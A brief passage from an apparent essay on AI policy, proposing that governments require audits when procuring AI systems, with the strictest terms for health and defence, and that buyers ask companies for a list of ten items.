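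Governments could act sooner as customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with the strictest terms for areas such as health and defence. A health ministry choosing between two models could likewise ask each company for the ten items and disregard any claim that came without them.
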